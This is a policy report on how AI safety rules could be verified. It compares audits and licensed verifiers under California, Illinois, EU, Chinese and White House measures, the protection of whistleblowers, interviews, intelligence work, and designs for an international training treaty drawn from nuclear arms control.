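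The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have had such standards for company accounts for decades, but methods for auditing frontier AI are new and disputed, so the first auditors will have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. The penalty gives developers only a modest reason to pay for a thorough audit. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would cost at least as much as the largest fine for skipping the first audit.

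### Licensed verifiers and the risk of leniency

In Illinois, each developer finds its own auditor. The nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license the auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a government decides what outcomes AI systems must meet, such as a maximum level of risk, and competing IVOs made up of experts work out how to test for them. Developers volunteer for the tests, and those that pass gain a mark of trust and some legal protection.

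The argument for such a market is that governments are too slow and lack the technical skill to write detailed tests, while companies have too little reason to put the public first. Verifiers competing for business would have a reason to improve their methods. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, reports that evaluators typically try a handful of prompts, though some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. A verifier could attract customers by learning to catch such failures.

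Verifiers have a conflict of interest because the developers they check are their customers. Suppose one verifier catches nine serious faults in ten, another catches five in ten, and both award the same seal. A developer that wants the seal quickly has good reason to pick the second. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated ones later failed. There are only a few frontier developers, so a strict verifier with three clients might lose a third of its income if one left.

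A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would have to detect the leniency first. A high pass rate wouldn't prove it, because the verifier's clients may have safer models. Officials would need to retest a sample of the models that each verifier had passed. This takes some of the expertise that Fathom says governments lack, but much less than testing every model themselves. Insurers could also help, because they lose money when a certified model causes harm and so have a reason to prefer strict verifiers.

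California adopted a weakened version of the model when Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. An analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists Fathom as the bill's source. Originally, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

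The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, drops both provisions. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and procedures for removing them. IVOs may charge developers the market rate, but their pay may not depend on what they find. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If they do and pass the audit, they can cite it in a lawsuit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

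SB 813 therefore keeps Fathom's approved verifiers but leaves out most of the legal reward and the safety outcomes that the government was supposed to set. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the verifiers may attract few customers. Attendees at Fathom's own workshop had heard that industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak. The law also does little to expose lenient verifiers, because each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but not on how many developers passed.

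Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the rules for auditors, who may not have interests that would impair their independence, review systems they helped to build, or assign staff who held a relevant job at the company within the previous year. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job at the company for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to be lenient.

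The auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Without this rule, a company could restrict an audit and advertise the result as a clean pass. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the register. California-licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

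### Official powers in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model presumed to pose systemic risk to notify the European Commission. The provider must also keep records of how it trained the model, including the compute it used, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties without having to rely on an auditor chosen by the developer.

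The Act gives the Commission powers that no American state has. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documents. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that supplies false or incomplete information, or refuses access, faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

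The duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. They might not cover a research model that a company has not released, like the one behind most of the July attack.

China checks services before the public can use them. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a national technical standard, the provider should put at least 1,000 questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so passing is weak evidence about whether the model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

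Chinese officials can also inspect a provider and make it explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. Under the filing rules, a provider that submits false material can lose its registration and, in serious cases, pay a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. Losing the right to operate would cost a large company far more. The Interim Measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they leave out much of what would need checking under a treaty on frontier training.

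### The White House Accord

The US government has so far asked companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement.

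*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord's drafters left open the possibility of turning its terms into law later.

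On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the announcement, does not name an auditor for any of the six companies.

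According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common official auditor and no single testing method. Because it accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to meet the requirement with groups they already host, even where those groups examine only one kind of risk. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and none of the accord's four layers of control includes a report to the government or the public.

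Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work. The question is still a good one, because a company could hire a weak auditor, receive a favourable report and keep the details private without breaking the accord. Making false public claims about the result would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers.

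The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump created in October, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. It could recommend stronger checks, although Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

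### What an authority can check for itself

| Instrument | What the developer must disclose | Who checks, and what they can examine | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training records, risk tests and serious incidents | The Commission: documents, the model and source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing before public launch | The Cyberspace Administration: training data and algorithms | Loss of registration; up to 100,000 yuan |
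| California SB 53 | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries and incidents | The state receives reports; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California, plus owners and contacts | A state office reviews incident reports; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus the audit report | From 2028, an auditor the developer hires: compliance and internal controls | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for a document that breaks the rules |
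| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; auditors disclose their methods and standards | A state agency checks the auditors | The auditor can lose its designation or registration |
| White House Accord | Nothing to the public or government | An auditor the developer hires: whether safeguards work | None |

Only the European Commission and the Chinese authorities can compel a developer to let them examine a model. The Commission could test a developer's claim that a model on the European market cannot help with a cyberattack. Chinese officials can mainly check whether a public service gives acceptable answers. American officials can test models only if the developer agrees. In June, Trump ordered a scheme for examining frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

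American states can confirm that a developer published its framework and filed its reports on time, but they have no routine way to check whether the developer follows the framework. Illinois will begin to receive an auditor's opinion on that in 2028. If California's attorney general doubts a developer's claim that it follows its framework, the Illinois audit may be the best evidence available.

None of these laws or accords requires anyone to account for all of a company's compute. The European Commission can ask how many operations went into training a particular model, and US export rules create some records of where chips go, but no authority can use these powers to confirm that a company has declared all the work its chips did. If a government today capped the share of compute that companies could use for capabilities research, it would have to trust the companies' own figures.

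Internal models are almost as hard to check. Developers write the risk summaries that the three American states will receive, and a developer can leave out a model that its managers want to hide. Staff who work on the model are the most likely to notice the omission, and Illinois' Act forbids developers to punish covered employees for disclosing violations.

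## What can employees, interviews and intelligence services reveal?

A developer that hides a model from its auditors still needs staff to prepare the data, start the training run and keep the chips working, and any of them could tell a verifier. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe rely on what such people know: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. None requires new chips or sensors, so states could start using them at short notice.

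People also know things that instruments can't measure. A power meter can't find a data centre that the verifier has never heard of, but builders, guards and chip suppliers know where it is, and finance staff know about the payments for it. If a company logs a job as safety research when it is really meant to make a model more capable, the researchers who proposed it probably know. Staff can also expose attempts to defeat other checks. Someone with chipmaking experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many people at the manufacturer would know about the change.

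Frontier projects have involved many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper 529, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper 1,254. The companies counted differently, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

### Whistleblower programmes

Whistleblowers report violations deliberately. A formal programme gives them a confidential channel to the verifier, protects them from punishment and may pay them. Baker and colleagues want the prover and verifier to agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose and what the verifier may ask. An employee could describe a suspected violation and say where to look for evidence, but could not hand over weights, data or code. If the verifier pressed for trade secrets, employees could tell the prover.

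Employees may not realise that they have seen a violation. For example, an engineer might know that her team used 8,000 chips in March, but not that her company declared only 3,000. Baker and colleagues suggest letting her use a guarded computer to read the declarations about her own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but could not see her screen. The verifier would take a hash of the declarations to check that the company had not shown her a different version.

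Rewards can also persuade people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps it collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. But rewards tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when somebody has independently confirmed the report. A treaty body that collected no fines would need another way to fund rewards.

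### When the state is the violator

Laws that protect whistleblowers from their employers rely on courts and police to enforce them, so they are little use when the whistleblower's own government is breaking the treaty. That government might also film employees at work or tamper with their computers, which would make even encrypted messages unsafe to send.

Baker and colleagues propose face-to-face meetings instead. The verifier would secure a building near the developer's offices, and the treaty would require the prover to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the prover could not tell who had reported something. Whistleblowers could receive asylum, although that may not be enough for someone whose family cannot leave.

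The prover might send impostors or keep some employees away. The verifier could search research papers and social media for employees who were kept away, and ask the people it meets questions that somebody in their job should be able to answer. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier could not meet everyone and would have to concentrate on those most likely to know about a violation.

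Even a government that was obeying the treaty would have reason to fear these meetings, because a rival could use them to recruit its scientists as spies. The privacy that protects whistleblowers would also hide attempts at recruitment. An agreed list of questions reduces this risk only if employees report any questions that aren't on it.

### How likely is somebody to talk?

If n people know of a violation and each has a chance p of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is:

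1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 people each independently have a 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chance for AI workers, and the result depends heavily on it.

| People who know | Each person's chance of reporting in a year | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
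| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% |

A prover can lower both numbers. It can choose staff for their loyalty and watch them closely, which reduces each person's chance of reporting. It can also divide the work so that most of the 200 see only a harmless-looking part, while perhaps 20 understand the whole.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues often share the same reasons for keeping quiet. They may all believe that the project is vital to their country, or they may all have seen the last person who complained punished. Suppose it is equally likely that the staff are all too loyal to report or that each of them independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 200 people falls from 87 per cent to 49 per cent.

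The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how far a state can go to stop employees from exposing secret work. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each had had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of exposing it, the secret would almost certainly have come out within a year. But many workers did not know the programme's real purpose, the security services watched those who did, and few of them could travel abroad.

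Western governments had suspicions but badly underestimated the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments used his account to confront the Soviet government in private. Soviet officials denied the violation even after foreign experts visited several sites in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. Pasechnik defected about 15 years after the ban took effect, whereas a verifier of AI training would need to learn of a violation within months.

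Automation could also reduce the number of people who know about a violation. If AI agents do most of the research, a developer might need only a few trusted managers to run a secret project, though it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

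### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. For example, an inspector can ask people separately when a training run started, how many chips it used and who approved it, then compare their answers with each other and with the company's logs. People who have agreed on a false story may not have prepared for every question. Honest people also forget and contradict each other, so one inconsistency is a reason to ask more questions, but several that point to the same undisclosed project are much more serious.

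The verifier must be free to choose whom to interview and to speak with those people without a manager present. Apollo's embedded evaluators at OpenAI do not yet have this freedom.

A formal right to private interviews may not be enough. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country. Iraqi scientists at first refused to speak without an official present. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so it would have been wrong to treat their refusal as proof that it did.

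Lie detectors do not reliably solve this problem. The polygraph records signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating, which fear can change as easily as lying can. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found the polygraph too inaccurate for screening employees in security jobs. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 15 per cent of honest people. If 5 of 200 employees are lying, it will flag 4 of them along with about 29 who are telling the truth. Baker and colleagues note that better technology would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

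### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can look for violations without the prover's consent. Human intelligence comes from informants, who might work for a developer or a supplier of cooling equipment. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, such as calls between officials planning a secret data centre. With cyber intelligence, an agency breaks into computers to find purchase orders or records of jobs. Satellite images can then help check what these sources suggest.

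Cyber spying is a particular problem for AI because an agency looking for evidence of a forbidden training run might also be able to steal the model's weights, and the developer could not easily tell which the agency was after. An honest developer would therefore try just as hard as a dishonest one to keep the agency out.

Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran had been building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, a project their intelligence services had followed for some time. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently after learning that it had been discovered, and argued that it had not yet been required to do so. The IAEA disagreed, and its inspectors visited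 the site the following month.

The inspectors' visit gave other countries evidence that did not depend on trusting Western spies. Intelligence is often hard to share directly. If a government publishes an intercepted call, the speakers learn that somebody can listen to them, and if it publishes a document that only five people had seen, it puts all five under suspicion. A government may therefore wait to share what it knows, or ask others to take its word for it.

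Taking a government's word can lead to serious mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed that he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence did not let American officers question him directly until after the invasion. Protecting a source can make lies harder to detect, which is a strong reason to use intelligence to choose where to inspect and not as the final proof.

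Countries with weaker intelligence services would depend on countries with stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement that included the United States and China, other countries might trust each to watch the other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. But each might also want to make a false accusation, or to keep quiet about a violation in return for something else.

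### What protection do AI employees have now?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

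Newer laws and proposals go further, but they differ in whom they protect.

| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the Act; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
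| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office, national authorities, the employer, and in some cases the public |
| Proposed federal Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; security flaws that could allow theft of advanced AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

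California's protection leaves out many people who would know about a secret project. A technician who found undeclared racks of chips would probably not qualify, because assessing catastrophic risk is not part of the job. The state's general employment law still protects a technician who reports lawbreaking, but not necessarily one who reports a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

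The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, and the office can send them follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Staff outside the EU can use the channel too, but a European court may be able to do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

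The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let employees who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and sue if the department has not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, compensation and twice their lost pay, but the bill offers no reward for whistleblowing. Companies could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that employees would have to act in good faith but would not need to prove that anyone had broken the law.

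The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's sponsors include three Republicans and three Democrats, and 22 groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

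Even a strong law can leave an employee unsure of protection, because it is hard to prove why a company dismissed somebody. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal, and she disputes the reason the company gave.

Developers also have their own whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published one in 2024 that recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic set up a way for staff to report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern.

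An internal reporting channel works only if managers act on what they hear. Some OpenAI staff warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives brushed the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times report summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public learned of the warnings from the newspaper.

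A treaty would need protections that none of these measures clearly provides. The federal bill covers only "lawful" disclosures and does not mention foreign or international inspectors. An American engineer who told a treaty body about a secret government training run might therefore not be protected by the bill and could face prosecution for revealing classified information. Each state that joined would have to change its secrecy laws to let its citizens report it to the treaty body.

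## How would an international agreement on AI be monitored?

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so nobody has had to run a monitoring system for one. But researchers have designed several, and four show the main choices. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Harack and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement states could verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban on large training runs and includes the full text of a treaty. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on 24 November 2026 about how the United States and China could check each other.

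| Design | Rule to verify | Access the verifier needs | Who runs it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on models, data or code that involves thousands of chips for months | Devices in or beside the chips; private contact with staff | States check one another, and several must approve any enforcement | People could start soon; devices need substantial research |
| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreement, from sharing chips to regulating data centres | Recording hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre | States directly, or an international body | Some agreements now; data-centre rules within a few years |
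| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; limits on research | Inspectors continuously on site | A US-China council with a technical body | Technically sufficient now, in their view, but without political support |
| Shih and colleagues | No single rule; broad goals turned into claims that a verifier can check | Depends on the claim | Still to be worked out by both countries | Varies from method to method |

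### Six layers and their shared weaknesses

Baker and colleagues sort their six layers by where the evidence comes from. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer has its own method for each of the four subgoals, so they argue that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance alone. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements because a prover can evade these more easily.

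To cheat undetected, a party to the agreement would have to evade all six layers. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, independent of the others, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5 to the power of 6). But some layers share weaknesses. A hidden site full of untracked chips might be detectable only by the three layers that rely on people, which on the same assumptions would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. Those three could also fail together, because employees loyal enough to keep quiet will probably also lie in interviews and refuse to work for a foreign intelligence service.

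The case for the six layers rests on published research, 18 interviews with experts and the researchers' analysis. The researchers found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make much more progress. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on people at first and add devices later.

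### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would still hold if technology or politics changed. They assume that developers can spread a training run over many sites, and that algorithms may improve rapidly, which would let a small number of chips do far more. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate that work too.

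They find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, but that some activities, especially the use of AI in weapons, will remain very hard to verify. They also find that research and policy work done now could widen the range of agreements open to states later. Their ratings of six example agreements show that the prospects for verification are uneven.

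| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
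| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could today verify only agreements that involve giving or sharing something. They cannot yet verify agreements that would restrain them, because satellites and spies can reveal how many data centres a country has built but very little about what the chips inside are computing. Finding that out requires cooperation from the state being checked. Harack and colleagues propose that each data centre install simple, narrow-purpose hardware to support verification, and that the two sides set up a separate data centre, inspected by both, to run tests on secret material without disclosing it. The ratings are expert judgements, and the five-year estimate assumes an effort that no government has announced.

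### A ban with inspectors on site

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Developers have already exceeded the upper limit with models well short of the frontier. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

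Such a low limit makes verification harder, because a verifier would have to find much smaller sites than most proposals focus on. At 40 per cent utilisation, 3,000 H100 chips running for 90 days perform about 10^25 FLOP. This is roughly the smallest activity that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale, and it is about nine times the limit. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month while drawing about 1.4 megawatts.

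The treaty would place nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside one. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the banned level, so their owner could still run small experiments. Somebody could try to link 60 such groups over the internet, but would need all 60 owners to keep it secret. Intelligence agencies and police in the member states would search for existing chips using supply records, power data and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Operators would have to switch off any group of chips if no check could show that it was being used within the rules.

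Scher and colleagues can call their plan technically sufficient today, even though many verification tools are unfinished, because it allows chips to be switched off. An inspector needs no special instrument to confirm that a machine has no power. David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as a non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. On this view, verification technology matters mostly because it would make a strict agreement less expensive. That seems right for a total ban, but not for a rule that lets training continue under conditions, because a verifier cannot check those conditions by cutting the power.

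Better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they are allowed, so the treaty would also prohibit some work on algorithms, with interviews and whistleblowers as the main checks. This prohibition is the weakest part of the design because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a laptop or on paper, without using any monitored chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that progress in AI methods could make their plan less effective.

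They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative carries an unacceptable risk of human extinction. A government that thought the risk was much lower would have little reason to accept inspectors in every large data centre.

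Shih and colleagues are less specific. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and interviews would fit under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and network taps or chip features under infrastructure. They say practical arrangements will need further research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The paper's main importance may be that Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a common vocabulary, because Beijing could easily dismiss an American design for inspecting Chinese data centres.

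### Which nuclear methods carry over?

All these designs borrow from nuclear arms control, where rivals have monitored each other for decades. Mauricio Baker, who later led the work on the six layers, examined that history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would need to start an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

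Monitoring a few factories is an arms control method that suits AI well. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at AI chip factories could similarly count the chips leaving. Harack and colleagues observe that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options towards the end of the Cold War.

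Nuclear material accounting also carries over to compute, with similar limits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure the total to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or enough for roughly ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and visits, which show whether anyone has moved material or opened a container. Compute accounts with an error of 6 per cent would also need to be supplemented with other evidence.

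Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss secret work, as they did in Iraq. Until 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at the same complex the agency had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors similar powers from the start, because a state could train a forbidden model in far less than the six years it took to write the new rules.

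Other parts of the comparison with nuclear weapons fail. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can find on walls or equipment years later, but a forbidden training run leaves no such trace once someone erases the memory. A chip that trained a banned model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Inspectors can watch a state destroy a missile, but no one can show that every copy of a model has been deleted. Most AI chips also belong to private companies with trade secrets to protect and customers to serve, while nuclear weapons belong to states and have no commercial use.

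A verifier who holds a commitment to an old computing job can have the job run again and compare the results to check whether the operator told the truth. Nuclear inspectors never had this advantage, because the same uranium can't be enriched twice.

Nuclear and chemical agreements also gave states a reason to join. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA supports the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does the same for chemistry. An AI agreement could offer members useful applications of AI in return for accepting inspections. This would appeal most to countries without advanced AI and would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have it.

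### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two countries also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

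Suppose that 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find at least one test 28 per cent of the time, and seven visits would do so 55 per cent of the time. Good intelligence would improve both figures, but neither government could calculate how much risk to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that in the real negotiations, the figures of three and seven visits were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, because each visit brought reassurance but also a chance to spy.

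Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to settle how many surprise inspections to allow each year, how many computing jobs to re-run as a check, and how large a hidden data centre they could tolerate. Better monitoring tools would narrow disagreement over these limits but would not end it.

Later nuclear talks suggest that rivals can make progress on verification by trying out the methods together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, partly because American officials doubted they could verify it. In 1988 scientists from each country used their own equipment to measure an explosion at the other's test site. This gave both governments direct experience of the methods before they accepted stronger verification rules.

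The United States and China could run a comparable trial on a small group of AI chips without first agreeing to limit anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification methods are well suited to joint work between rivals. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could conduct research on verification that both would trust. A trial would require care because learning to detect cheating also teaches engineers how someone might avoid detection.

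### Can better verification make agreement harder?

*Proving the Negative* argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Its test case is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. Each would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other was building.

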